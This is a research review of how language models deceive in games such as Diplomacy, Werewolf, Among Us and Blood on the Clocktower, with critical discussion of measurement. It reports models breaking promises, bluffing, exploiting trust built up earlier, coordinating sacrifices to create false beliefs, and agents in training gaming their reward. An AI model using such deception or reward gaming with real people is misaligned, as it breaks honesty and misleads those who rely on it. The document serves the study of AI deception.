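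The human players did not always meet this standard either. In one of the 24 games, Germany asked France to keep Burgundy clear. The person playing France answered, "Yes, we can do that," marked the message as true, and then moved into Burgundy. France may have changed plans or marked the message wrongly, and the transcript can't show which. In the researchers' sample, experts found 13 messages that looked like lies but had not been marked that way by their senders.

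Park and colleagues' definition of deception requires a regular pattern. Under that definition, the best evidence that Cicero deceived may be the excuse that Zijlstra describes, which Park and colleagues did not mention. The excuse was false, Cicero used it quite often, and it kept allies cooperating after moves that had hurt them. Nobody has published a count of how often it appears in the league transcripts.

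## General language models that negotiate and break promises, 2025 and 2026

Cicero's developers trained it on the conversations of human players and gave it a separate planner for its moves. By 2025, general language models could play full-press Diplomacy with no special training. In these systems, one model both writes the messages and chooses the orders, and no filter checks the messages against the orders. The models break many of their promises, but it is much harder to say how many were false from the start.

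### Getting an untrained model to play Diplomacy

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, presented software that lets almost any language model play the full game. Each turn works like this:

1. The software turns the board into text. For each unit, it lists the neighbouring provinces, the nearest enemy units and the nearest supply centres to capture. The model also sees recent orders, its own goals, its rating of every other player on a five-step scale from enemy to ally, and its private diary.
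2. The models exchange private or public messages, usually in three rounds. Within a round they all write at the same time.
3. Each model writes a private summary of what it has agreed, what it intends to do and whether it means to keep its agreements. The instructions warn that it will not see the full conversation when it chooses its orders.
4. The model receives a list of legal moves and writes its orders. If its answer is late or invalid, the software asks again, and if that fails, it orders the unit to stay where it is.

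The standard instructions tell the model to aim for 18 supply centres, expand aggressively and avoid leaving units idle. They don't tell it to lie, although the summary step reminds it every turn that it could choose to break an agreement.

In the main test, the model under study played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters. Larger models generally did better, and OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 had the highest scores, which were nearly equal. When the researchers removed the conversation, o3 had a clear lead. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with its neighbours had made it reluctant to attack them. That is possible, but they didn't test whether conversation really changed the gap between o3 and Kimi-K2.

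### How often the models broke their promises

To count broken promises, the researchers took eight games from each of four models. One copy of GPT-4o read France's messages, picked out the promises and sorted them into four kinds. Another copy compared each promise with the orders that followed. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%, with the other two models in between. The table shows the share of each kind of promise that each model broke.

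| Model | Not to attack, or to protect | To stay out of a conflict | To attack together | To support a unit or position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Mistral-Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |

Part of the difference between models comes from what they promised. Nearly half of Kimi-K2's promises were to attack together, compared with 5% of Mistral-Small's, and every model broke most promises of that kind. If all four models had made each kind of promise equally often, Kimi-K2 would have broken 53% and Mistral-Small 52%. Gemini 2.5 Flash would still have been the most reliable, breaking 39%.

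Duffy and colleagues think the models have some understanding of the strategic disadvantages of keeping a promise, because they keep the promises that are easy to keep and break the ones that would limit their freedom. But the models may also break promises of support more often because these are harder to carry out. They require one particular order, correctly written, on the right turn, whereas a player can keep a promise to stay out of a province by doing nothing.

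Suppose a model playing France writes to Germany, "Let's take Belgium together. My army in Picardy will support yours from the Ruhr." To keep this promise, the model has to name the German army and that army's destination in its order. The list of legal moves leaves out support for other players' units, so the model has to work out that order itself. If it names a German army in Holland when there isn't one there, the game rejects the order and the French army stays put. The judge can then mark the promise as broken, because it is instructed to count a failure to act as a violation.

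The game rejected between 6% and 14% of orders, depending on the model, and models also left many units idle. With basic instructions, Mistral-Small ordered its units to hold 59% of the time. A model that does nothing that often will keep most of its promises not to attack and break most of its promises to help, without planning to do either.

The judge's instructions also defined promises broadly, counting any suggestion that began with "Let's" or "We should" and conditional offers, such as help for Germany if Germany first leaves Munich. The judge had to use the sender's own orders to decide whether the promise was kept, and those orders don't show whether Germany left.

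These explanations don't account for the whole result. Invalid orders are too rare to produce failure rates of 60% or more, and breaking a promise to stay neutral usually requires a move. The rates of 10% to 30% for neutrality are therefore better evidence than the overall averages that models went back on their word, though they don't show that a model was insincere when it made the promise.

The judge itself is another source of doubt. Three runs of GPT-4o on the same 50 messages agreed 84% of the time. Their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond what chance would produce, was 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This was GPT-4o agreeing with itself, so it says little about whether a person would have given the same verdicts. (Cicero's much lower rates aren't comparable with these, because they were shares of all messages and not of promises.)

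Before choosing its orders, each model writes in a private summary whether it intends to keep its agreements. Researchers could use these summaries to separate the promises a model had decided to break from the ones it forgot or failed to carry out by mistake, but the judge that produced the published rates received only the promises and the orders. The summaries may not show what a model intended when it made a promise, because it writes them after the negotiation and may have changed its mind by then.

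In one game, Kimi-K2, playing France, demanded in autumn 1906 that Italy pull back two armies. In return it offered peace, and said it would move an army to Tuscany and discuss a demilitarised zone in the Alps. Italy did everything it asked. In spring 1908 France attacked Rome from Tuscany, and Kimi-K2 wrote in its diary that this "disrupts Italy's southern holdings and prepares for further expansion". The attack was clearly deliberate, but the quoted entry doesn't mention the agreement or indicate what Kimi-K2 had intended when it made the offer more than a year earlier in the game.

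In another game Kimi-K2 was the victim. Playing Turkey, it gave up Constantinople to o3's Russia in exchange for a ceasefire, and on the next turn Russia tried to take Ankara too. Duffy and colleagues take the two games as a sign that Kimi-K2 bullies weak opponents and submits to strong ones. But it was playing different countries in very different positions, and one game of each is little evidence.

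### Lies and apologies against a small model

The same researchers also tested which methods of persuasion work on a model. They set up a position in which all six other players considered Turkey an enemy, then told the model playing Turkey to win them over using an assigned method, such as reasoning, apologising, lying, or appealing to empathy or fairness. Three models took turns as Turkey, with 20 trials for each method. An attempt succeeded if another player raised its rating of Turkey from "enemy" by at least one step.

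Lying succeeded 11% of the time. Lying and apologising worked much better than the other three methods, whose success rates were too low to distinguish from zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were the most persuasive, while GPT-4.1-mini almost never succeeded with any of the five methods.

Mistral-Small played every target, so the result may reflect the weaknesses of one small model. The trials also covered a single round of negotiation and measured only the target's opinion of Turkey. A player that upgrades Turkey from "enemy" to "unfriendly" may still attack it. The models lied because their instructions required it, so the trials measure how well lies work, not how readily models tell them. What the researchers call a "sincere apology" was also an assigned tactic.

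### Whether models negotiate like people

Negotiating more like people do might change how much a model misleads them. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, took 1,000 negotiations from human games and had three open models write a reply in place of one of the players. Another model then labelled every message for eight tactics, including discussing moves, giving reasons, passing on information about a third player, and several kinds of friendly or emotional remark.

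Magistral, a model with 24 billion parameters, came closest to the human mix. A small Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 was furthest from it, and had particular trouble with talk about moves and shared information. In the human games, players who discussed moves more tended to gain more supply centres (a correlation of 0.24), although players with more allies may have had more to discuss.

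None of the eight tactics concerns whether a message is true, so a fake plan to attack Turkey counts as discussing moves, just as a real one does. The researchers then trained the models further on 18,420 human messages to make their style more human. They chose messages from periods in which the sender gained supply centres, whether the sender did so honestly or by fooling an ally. The training brought the models' style closer to people's, but nobody measured its effect on their honesty.

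### A secret missile silo

A model's training data may include plenty of advice about betraying allies in Diplomacy. *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) uses a new game instead. Two models fight on a small grid, each trying to destroy the other's base, and each sees only what is near its own units. Every turn, a model can take up to three actions and send one message. A nuclear missile wins the match unless the opponent launches one on the same turn. To launch, a player needs a missile silo, 25 units of uranium and the location of the enemy base. Neither player can see how much uranium the other has.

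The instructions explained the rules and the ways to win, and didn't suggest bluffing or hiding anything. Fifteen models played 54 matches, and missiles decided 46 of them. Ricci compared each message with what the sender did on the same turn:

| Action | Turns in which the message announced it |
|---|---|
| Building a missile silo | 14% |
| Attacking | 22% |
| Producing tanks | 41% |
| Launching a missile | 48% |

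Models were about as open about producing fighters and drones as they were about producing tanks. When they built a silo, they sent a peaceful or economic message instead 36% of the time, such as "peaceful development continues".

Some of this may be concealment, but messages were optional, and Ricci points out that a model busy with three actions may just not have mentioned the silo. Models also announced few of their attacks, even though the victim finds out anyway, which supports Ricci's caution. Silence about a silo is also weak evidence of deception because missiles win most matches, so any sensible opponent should expect one. "Peaceful development continues" is a better candidate for deception, since it encourages the opponent to believe something false. The keyword search used to code the messages can't separate such statements from harmless ones about mining.

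Ricci also reports "genuine emergent deception" among losing models, which made threats or boasts in 28% of their messages over the last four turns, compared with 27% for winning models. Because the rates are so similar, the threats may only be how these models talk near the end of a war game. Losing models also often didn't know they were losing, because a launch stays secret until the missile lands, and a threat from a player who still expects to win isn't a bluff.

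The one match that ended in peace offers a better example of a bluff. DeepSeek V4 Pro told GLM 5.2 that it had 25 uranium and a working silo, and offered a draw. GLM 5.2 had only 11 uranium and accepted, saying the claim was credible. Ricci gives DeepSeek's actual stock as 24, one short of what it needed. Ricci treats this as successful deterrence, but if the figure is for the same moment, DeepSeek got its draw with a false statement about something its opponent couldn't check. The statement may have been a lie, or DeepSeek may have been counting the uranium due on its next turn.

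Models accepted few other offers: one of 14 peace proposals, three of 46 ceasefire offers and three of 59 ultimatums. Such low rates are roughly what one would expect in a contest this close to zero-sum.

### Signals and actions in a simulated nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a game in which two models lead rival nuclear powers. Each turn, they assess the situation, predict the rival's next move, and then choose a public signal of what they intend and an action. The game allows the action to differ from the signal. The options range from surrender to all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, totalling 329 turns.

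The models' actions matched their signals about 70% of the time. Claude and GPT-5.2 were consistent in 72% to 75% of cases, and Gemini in only 50%. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time, but once the crisis turned nuclear, 60% to 70% of its actions went further than it had announced.

Payne concludes that Claude deliberately built trust in order to exploit it. The best evidence is a passage quoted in *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne's summary for general readers. Claude wrote there that its rival probably expected more restraint, and that "this dramatic escalation exploits that miscalculation". Claude had noticed a false belief and meant to profit from it, but it is less clear whether it had deliberately created that belief over many earlier turns. The research paper presents another passage as Claude's admission of the strategy, but there Claude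 only explains why it is going further than it expects its rival to go. The instructions required such an explanation, and the passage doesn't mention Claude's own signal.

The example given for GPT-5.2 is weaker still. In a game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 behaved with restraint for 18 turns, then on turn 19 signalled a large nuclear campaign and chose exactly that campaign. The simulation includes random accidents that push some actions to a higher level, and one of these turned the campaign into all-out nuclear war. Payne presents this as a model exploiting its reputation for not following through, but GPT-5.2's signal on that turn was honest. It had misled more on the turn before, when it announced a serious escalation and then did very little, which is closer to a bluff.

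If Payne recorded other accidents in the same way, some of the measured gaps between signals and actions are accidents too. Accidents affect only 5% to 15% of nuclear-level actions, so they can't explain most of Claude's gaps.

A more basic problem with treating the gaps as deception is the timing of the signals. Payne describes signals as a way to communicate within a turn, but according to the detailed procedure, a rival sees a signal only on the following turn, together with the action. A false signal therefore couldn't fool a rival about the current turn, and could only change what the rival expected later. The 30% of signals that didn't match the action measure inconsistency, and perhaps attempted deception, but not how often one model deceived another.

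These studies don't show a trend toward more or less honesty in newer models, because the games and measures changed along with the models. Google's Flash models appear in three of the studies. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most reliable of four models in Diplomacy, Gemini 3 Flash was the least consistent of three in Payne's crises, and Gemini 3.5 Flash hardly ever made threats when it was losing in Age of LLM. Duffy and colleagues found no clear link between a model's size and how often it broke promises.

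### When messages bind nobody

Economists call promises that nobody can enforce "cheap talk", because they are free to send and don't bind the sender. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) tested how such messages affect four small open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Pairs of copies of the same model played ten rounds of one of four games in which each player chose A or B. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which a player earns more by choosing B whatever the other does, but both earn more if both choose A than if both choose B. In half of the 19,200 pairs, the players exchanged one-sentence messages before every choice.

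Players changed their choice from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. They also cooperated more with messages. In the prisoner's dilemma, the share of rounds in which both players chose A rose from 42% to 72%.

The average overstates the stabilising effect of messages because two of the models, Qwen and Granite, switched between A and B almost every round when they couldn't exchange messages, even in a game where A was always the better choice. Messages largely stopped this. The other two models changed much less, by 14.5 and 8.3 percentage points, and in a few social or team settings messages made them less steady.

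Some of the effect had nothing to do with negotiation. In a follow-up, Lorè and colleagues replaced the partner's message with irrelevant sentences, such as "The sky is blue." This made Qwen's predicted choices steadier by about 7 percentage points, compared with 13 for a real message. When they labelled the irrelevant sentences as coming from the partner, Qwen became less steady than with no message at all. So Qwen responded both to what its partner wrote and to the presence of extra text.

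The experiment measured how steady each player's choices were, not whether the player was honest, so one that promised A every round and always chose B would count as perfectly steady. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player could have gained from a partner's trust in a false promise to cooperate only in rounds where one player chose A and the other chose B. With messages, these made up about 20% of rounds, compared with 33% without them. The published analysis doesn't compare players' messages with their choices, so it is unknown how many of these rounds followed a false promise.

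## Language models in Werewolf and similar games, 2023 to 2026

Social deduction games require some players to deceive. A werewolf who answers every question truthfully will lose almost at once, whereas a Diplomacy player can win without breaking a promise. Because the software assigns the roles and tells each model to win, a lie from a model playing a werewolf is weak evidence of how readily it would lie elsewhere. These games are better for measuring how well models deceive when the rules call for it. By late 2026, the best models could agree on a deception in private and keep it up until the end of a game.

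### How a model plays a hidden role

A player in these games is a language model plus a program that decides what the model may see and turns its answers into moves. On Game Arena, Werewolf has eight players: two wolves, a seer, a doctor who can protect one person each night, and four ordinary villagers. According to Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, a turn works like this:

1. The program tells the model its role and its current task, and instructs it to put the team's victory ahead of its own survival.
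2. It adds a log of everything this player has been in a position to see, such as speeches, votes and deaths. If the log is too long for the model, the program drops the oldest quarter and tries again.
3. The model writes private reasoning, which no other player sees.
4. It gives an action, which may be a speech, a vote or a choice of victim. If the program repeatedly can't read the answer, the model forfeits the turn.

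Suppose the seer correctly announces on the first morning that Dana is a wolf. The model playing Dana might reason privately that a bare denial won't be enough, then publicly claim to be the real seer and accuse somebody else. Each player speaks at most twice a day. They then vote one after another, so Dana's partner can see which way the vote is going before deciding whether to defend her. If the village exiles Dana, the program reveals her role, and everyone can look back at who supported her.

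Games where players move around need a different kind of memory. In *QUACK*, Yuan, Song and colleagues (2026) had models play a game like Among Us, in which crew members do tasks around a map while an impostor kills them. Each model received a running record of the rooms it had been in, the players it had seen come and go, and what happened at earlier meetings. It relied on this record when it told the others where it had been.

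### What the first agents could not do

The first language model agents for these games relied on prompts alone. In 2023 Aidan O'Gara built Hoodwinked, a text game with a secret killer. Other researchers had models play Werewolf or Avalon, a game in which a hidden minority tries to sabotage the group's missions. Researchers working on Avalon focused on reasoning about what other players were thinking and resisting their deception. In 2024 Google researchers presented Werewolf Arena, which matched different models against one another.

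Models at that time could take in much less text, so one early Werewolf agent used rules of thumb to choose which parts of the conversation to keep. Agents also had fixed habits. If a model playing a wolf tends to kill whoever comes first on the list of players, an opponent who notices can exploit the pattern.

*Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (2023) addressed these habits by having a language model propose statements and actions and a separate network, trained by reinforcement learning, choose among them. Each pairing of agents was tested over 100 games, with five copies of one agent playing the villagers and two copies of another playing the wolves. The new agent did better than four earlier designs, both as villagers and as wolves. In three of those designs the language model made every decision, and the fourth could only choose from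 a fixed list of types of statement.

Almost all of these games were played only in text, which made the agents' mistakes hard to diagnose. Yuan and colleagues point out that an agent can win while making unfounded claims or lose despite reasoning well, so the result of a game doesn't show whether the agent's claims and reasoning were sound.

### Training a model to persuade

Sarkar, Liu and Xia (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained the language model itself, without examples of human play. Their game is a simplified Among Us with four crewmates and one impostor on a small grid of rooms. Crewmates win by finishing their tasks or voting out the impostor. The impostor wins by killing until only one crewmate is left. When someone reports a body, living players each speak twice and then vote.

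The result of a game gives a model little information about whether any particular sentence helped, because a crewmate can vote for the right person and lose when the others don't, or vote for the wrong person and win. Sarkar and colleagues therefore supplemented the reward for winning with two signals that arrive during the discussion.

The first trains listening. Before the discussion and after every message, the software asks each living crewmate whom it would vote for right now. The model answers with a probability for each player, and training reduces

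−ln(probability given to the real impostor).

A crewmate that assigns a 25% probability to the real impostor gets a penalty of 1.39, and one that assigns 80% gets 0.22. The answers don't affect the game.

The second signal trains speaking. Let B be the sum, over all living crewmates, of the probability each gives to the real impostor. Then

reward for a message = B after the message − B before it.

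Suppose Green is the impostor, and the three surviving crewmates believe this with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 40%, so B, the sum, is 0.9. One of them says Green was leaving the room where the body lay. The probabilities rise to 50%, 60% and 60%, which brings B to 1.7, and the speaker earns the increase of 0.8.

Impostors train with the same formula reversed, so they earn points when a message makes the crewmates less sure of the truth. This training directly rewards them for causing false beliefs, whereas Cicero's training never rewarded a message.

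Sarkar and colleagues found that the crewmates also learned to make things up, often inventing evidence and saying whatever would convince the others to eject the real impostor. This is because the formula rewards moving people towards the right conclusion, and an invented sighting of Green gets the same reward as a real one if it is equally persuasive. A crewmate that strongly suspects Green therefore has an incentive to claim to have seen the murder. This is deception in the broad sense, because the listeners believe in an event that never happened, even though they end up right about Green.

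Without safeguards, the models learned several ways to cheat. When all the crewmates trained together, they sometimes learned to say nothing and vote out whoever spoke, which was always the impostor. At other times they all stayed in the starting room, where they would witness any murder. These tricks won nearly every game until an impostor learned about them. The researchers stopped this by keeping one crewmate's model fixed during training, so that it wouldn't follow any new convention. They also penalised the models for drifting away from ordinary language. When the penalty was too small, the discussions turned into random text, much as Facebook's bargaining programs had drifted away from English.

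The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model won less than 20% of its games as the crew, as did a 7-billion-parameter version. The smaller model often voted for the wrong player, and it invented details about the setting in its messages. The fully trained crew won about twice as often as one trained only on winning. Most of that gain came from the listening signal rather than the speaking reward. Against impostors trained to mislead it, the crew won between 51% and 56% of games.

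Those impostors copied the way crewmates talked and accused someone else when accused. Crewmates who hadn't witnessed the murder tended to back up other players' claims, sometimes including the impostor's. Untrained impostors did some of this too when they faced a strong crew, presumably because a language model tends to continue in the style of the messages before it, so the reward strengthened an existing tactic.

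### The leagues of 2025 and early 2026

By 2025 large general models could play without any such training, and companies began to rank them. The Decoder reported on a league run by the French start-up Foaster.ai, where seven models played 210 games of Werewolf, each with six players, two of them wolves. GPT-5 finished first with an Elo rating of 1,492 and won 96.7% of its games. Gemini 2.5 Pro was second with a rating of 1,261 and a 63.3% win rate, and GPT-oss-120B was last with 980 and 15%.

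Each pair of models played ten games, so each model played 60. GPT-5 won 58 and lost two. The Elo ratings understate this record, probably because they change only slightly after each game and 60 games weren't enough for them to catch up. Based on GPT-5's rating lead over the other six models, it would be expected to win about 87% of its games against them.

Foaster also measured how successfully the wolves manipulated the village. GPT-5 scored 93% on both the first and the second day. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 60% to 44%, and Kimi-K2 from 53% to 30%. The researchers say these scores fell because a lie gets harder to maintain as information accumulates, which makes sense, since the lie has to fit each new vote or death. But each model played the wolves in only about 30 games, and the second-day figures can include only games that lasted that long.

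Game Arena's Werewolf leaderboard, which Google made public in February 2026, is much larger, with 31,472 games among eight models. It also mixes different models within a team. This makes the models hard to rate, because a bad partner can make a good player lose, and some roles win more often than others no matter who plays them.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues start with each model's win rate in each role. They then set up an imaginary game with three players. Two of them each pick a model, and the third picks a role, such as seer. The first player's score is

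win rate of the first model in that role − win rate of the second model in that role,

and the second player's score is the same number with the sign reversed. If one model wins 60% of its games as seer and the other wins 50%, the first player scores 10 points and the second loses 10. The third player scores the size of the gap, so it looks for roles that separate the models.

The rating comes from a correlated equilibrium of this game. In such an equilibrium, a referee draws a combination of choices at random and tells each player only its own part, and no player can gain by ignoring the referee. Many such equilibria can exist, so the method uses the one that spreads its choices most widely over models and roles. A model's rating is its average advantage over the opponents and roles that the referee draws. The method also shrinks differences that could easily be due to luck.

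*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) introduced this kind of rating because, when a test contains many near-copies of one task, Elo favours models that are good at that task. In Werewolf, half of the players are ordinary villagers, so a plain average mostly measures how well a model plays a villager.

| Model | Equilibrium rating | Elo (last place = 0) |
|---|---|---|
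| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.10% | 151 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.36% | 124 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.12% | 122 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31% | 110 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67% | 96 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −5.23% | 50 |
| Grok 4 | −5.28% | 39 |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.78% | 0 |

Both methods rank the models in the same order. The best rating is close to zero because the equilibrium compares each model mainly with strong rivals. The results by role are more informative than the totals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did badly as the seer, who has to pass on secret information without making the village suspicious. They struggled to tell the truth convincingly, which loses games just as lying badly does.

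In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) writes that the two leading models noticed when a player's votes didn't match that player's public claims and used this to win over their teammates. Kelly also presents the game as a safe place to test how well a model deceives and how well it detects manipulation. A single rating combines the two abilities.

### Blood on the Clocktower

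Blood on the Clocktower is a more complicated relative of Werewolf. A Demon and its minions play against a larger good team. The Demon kills at night, and the village votes on an execution by day. Nearly every player has a special power, and some of the information good players receive is false, so a contradiction between two players doesn't prove that either is lying.

*The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (November 2026), describes 386 games between language models, which cost about $20,000 to run. Copies of one model played the whole good team and copies of another played the whole evil team. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, came first. It was about 430 Elo points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, which corresponds to winning about 92% of games between the two.

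The 92% is derived from the ratings, and 386 games spread over a whole league are too few to estimate it very precisely. Still, the lead is large enough that the improvement is probably real. On Clocktower Radio, a separate leaderboard that had recorded 1,322 games, models with around 30 matches each have margins of error of about 75 to 140 points.

Patel describes a game in which Astra played evil against Claude Opus 5.5. Harper, the Demon, was pretending to be the Investigator, a good character who learns that one of two players is a particular minion. Alex, one of Harper's minions, was the Baron, whose power had already taken effect and didn't depend on his survival. In a private message, Alex suggested that Harper accuse him: "I'm expendable, especially if an Undertaker can see Baron and bolster Harper." The Undertaker is a good character who learns the role of anyone the village executes.

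| Step | What the evil team knew | What the good team had reason to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Harper claims to be the Investigator | The claim is false | Harper may be telling the truth |
| Alex proposes the sacrifice in private | An Undertaker, if there is one, will back Harper up | Nothing new |
| Harper accuses Alex | The accusation is true, but Harper's source for it is false | Either Alex is evil or Harper is lying |
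| The village executes Alex | They have lost a player they could spare | The accusation is still unproven |
| The Undertaker announces that Alex was the Baron | The plan has worked | Alex was evil (true), so Harper is the Investigator (false) |

The village now trusted Harper more than anyone else, and Harper went on killing until evil won. This required very little lying. Harper lied about being the Investigator, but the accusation against Alex was correct, and the Undertaker, an honest player, reported a fact. The Undertaker then drew the conclusion the evil team wanted, "So Harper's ping was real" (a ping is the information a character receives). Harper actually knew about Alex because evil players start the game knowing one another.

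The good team's mistake was understandable. A Demon can gain trust by accusing its own minion only if Demons rarely do this, or if their opponents think it is rare. Suppose the good team thought there was a 60% chance that Harper was honest. An honest Investigator who has to guess between two players picks the minion half the time. If only one Demon in 20 would accuse its own minion, the Undertaker's news raises the chance that Harper is honest to 94%. If half of all Demons would do it, the chance stays at 60%.

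The evidence of intent is much better here than for Cicero. Alex described the false belief, and how it would arise, before Harper made the accusation. But sacrificing a partner is a familiar tactic among human players, so the models may well have learned it from text. One of the wolves in Foaster's league did something similar in 2025. Patel also chose this game because it was impressive, so it can't show how often Astra plays like this.

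Another of Patel's games, with Claude Opus 5.5 as evil and Claude Opus 4.6 as good, involved the Saint, a good character whose execution loses the game for the good team. The village had correctly identified the Demon, but nobody on the good team knew that one minion would become the new Demon if the old one died. That minion joined the accusers instead of defending the Demon, and proposed a bargain in which the village would execute the player claiming to be the Saint next if the game continued after the Demon's execution.

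This looked reasonable to the good team. Killing the Demon normally ends the game, so if the game continued, they would think they had killed an innocent player at the supposed Saint's urging. The real Saint accepted the deal as fair. The minion had told the truth about who the Demon was, but she deceived by leaving out why the game would continue.

### What a win rate hides

A rating for a team of copies is hard to compare with a rating for one player. Patel's 430 points separate two teams, each made up of copies of one model, so any advantage the stronger model has is repeated in every seat. On Game Arena, teams are mixed, and a model in one of the eight seats has little influence over the other seven. Only 151 Elo points separate first place from last there. With the two models on opposite sides, first-place Gemini 3 Pro would be expected to win about 70% of the time.

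Copies may also find it easier to work together. Alex's plan needed Harper to see its point at once, and Harper was the same model. Patel's games don't show whether Astra would coordinate as well with another company's model. Game Arena's results are more useful here. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues estimated how replacing one model with another affects a team. Putting in Gemini 3 Pro helped in every role, while the effect of putting in Claude Sonnet 4.5 depended on the role and on which model it replaced.

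The rules can heavily favour one side. In early tests of Game Arena's version of Werewolf, with Gemini 3 Pro playing all eight seats, the villagers won 73.4% of games. The seer revealed itself at the start and the doctor protected it every night, so the wolves couldn't kill the player who was exposing them, and clever lying did little to help them. A village with no seer or doctor that exiled a random player each day would win only about 23% of games.

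The organisers then changed the rules so that the doctor could no longer protect itself, or the same person two nights running. Tied votes now eliminated nobody, and the order of speaking and voting rotated. These changes lowered the villagers' win rate to 56.7% in games between copies of Gemini 3 Pro. The same rules may be less balanced for weaker models, which might not discover the strategy of having the seer reveal its role.

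Clocktower Radio runs its games in mirrored pairs, so each model plays both sides, and it reports the results for each side separately. The good team won 60% of all games. The table shows four of the 25 models on its spring 2026 leaderboard.

| Model | Rating | Wins as good | Wins as evil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 1747 ± 105 | 76% | 74% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 1743 ± 101 | 88% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1636 ± 77 | 68% | 42% |
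| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1227 ± 92 | 13% | 37% |

Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro have almost the same rating, but Kimi won more often as evil and MiMo more often as good. DeepSeek V3.2 is near the bottom because it played very badly as a villager. It won 37% of its games as evil, close to the 40% average. Claude Opus 4.6 was also close to average as evil, at 42%, but that is weak compared with its record as good. Each of these models played only about 30 mirrored matches, so the percentages are rough, but they fit a result from *Carrot-Parsnip*, a much simpler game, where models that were better at detecting deception weren't necessarily better at deceiving.

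A model that plays one game well may not play another well. In *Hidden role games as a trusted model eval*, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 won no more often than the weaker Gemini 3 Flash when they played as the wolves in One Night Ultimate Werewolf, a single-night version of the game.

The hidden side can also win without lying. On Clocktower Radio, good teams immediately lost 61 games by executing their own Saint, equal to about 11% of all evil victories, and in some of those games evil players may not have encouraged the execution. Hidden players can also gain an advantage through voting. *The Vote-Left Equilibrium* (2026) analyses The Traitors, a television game much like Werewolf. If the other players vote at random, the traitors, who know one another, can all vote for the same person and hide among the scattered votes. The proposed defence is for everyone to vote for the player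 on their left, which would make any other vote conspicuous. *Optimal Strategy in the Werewolf Game* (2024) likewise describes a refinement of random play that improves the wolves' chances and that a wolf can follow without saying anything false.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tried more detailed measures, with little success. The share of successful votes was close to 100% for every model, because players tend to agree on a target during the discussion and then vote together. A wolf that votes with the village also scores well, since joining the majority is a good way to hide. Survival was no more useful as a measure, because seers and wolves survived about half the time whichever model played them, and a player who dies to help the team, as Alex did, counts as a failure.

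## Telling lies, detecting lies and winning, measured separately

Winning is an unreliable measure of lying, because a werewolf can win with clumsy lies if the villagers are bad at noticing them, and can lose after fooling almost everyone. In late 2025, researchers therefore began to measure lying and lie detection directly. Some compared each statement with the record of the game. Others asked players at fixed points what they believed, or compared what speakers privately admitted with what listeners suspected. These methods measure different things, which is one reason their results differ on how well models lie.

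### One round, counted several ways

Suppose five players remain in a game of Werewolf. Ana is the only wolf left, Ben is the seer, and Cleo, Dev and Eli are ordinary villagers. After each statement, the other four players privately mark whether they think it is a lie.

| Speaker | Statement | True? | Listeners who call it a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | "I am the seer." | No | 2 (Ben, Dev) |
| Ana | "I checked Ben last night, and he is a wolf." | No | 2 (Ben, Dev) |
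| Ana | "I voted against Finn yesterday." | Yes | 0 |
| Ben | "I am the real seer." | Yes | 2 (Cleo, Eli) |
| Ben | "I checked Ana last night, and she is a wolf." | Yes | 2 (Cleo, Eli) |
| Cleo | "I voted against Finn yesterday." | No, she misremembers | 1 (Dev) |
| Dev | "Ana defended Finn yesterday." | Yes | 1 (Cleo) |
| Eli | "I voted against Finn too." | Yes | 0 |

Ana lied in two of her three statements, so her lie rate is 67%. Cleo's statement was also false, but she believed it. A program that only compared statements with the record would count three falsehoods in eight statements but could not distinguish Cleo's honest mistake from Ana's two lies.

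Four listeners judged each of Ana's two lies, and half of those eight judgements were right, so the detection rate is 50%. Listeners made 24 judgements of the other six statements and wrongly called the speaker a liar in six of those judgements, so the false-accusation rate is 25%. The detection rate means little without the false-accusation rate, because a listener who called every statement a lie would have a detection rate of 100%.

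Researchers also report precision, the share of accusations that are right, which here is four out of ten, or 40%. Precision depends heavily on how common lies are. If three quarters of all statements were lies, the same listeners would have a precision of 86% without being any better at telling lies from truth.

Ana then votes with Cleo and Eli to eliminate Ben, the village's seer, by three votes to two. Her lies fooled only two of her four listeners, but their votes and her own made a majority.

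Asking the players what they believe gives yet another result. Before the discussion, Ben is certain that Ana is the wolf, and the three villagers each put the chance at 25%. Afterwards, Ben is still certain, Dev says 90%, and Cleo and Eli each say 10%. Average suspicion of Ana rose from 44% to 53%, so by that measure she failed to deceive the village.

### Asking the speakers

Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025), in *WOLF*, relied on self-reports. They ran 100 games of Werewolf, each with two wolves, a seer, a doctor and four villagers. After every statement, the speaker privately reported whether it was deceptive and, if so, whether it worked by omission, distortion, misdirection or fabrication. The other players judged the same statement and gave it a suspicion score from 0 to 1. Each listener's running suspicion of a speaker then became

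0.7 × the new score + 0.3 × the old suspicion.

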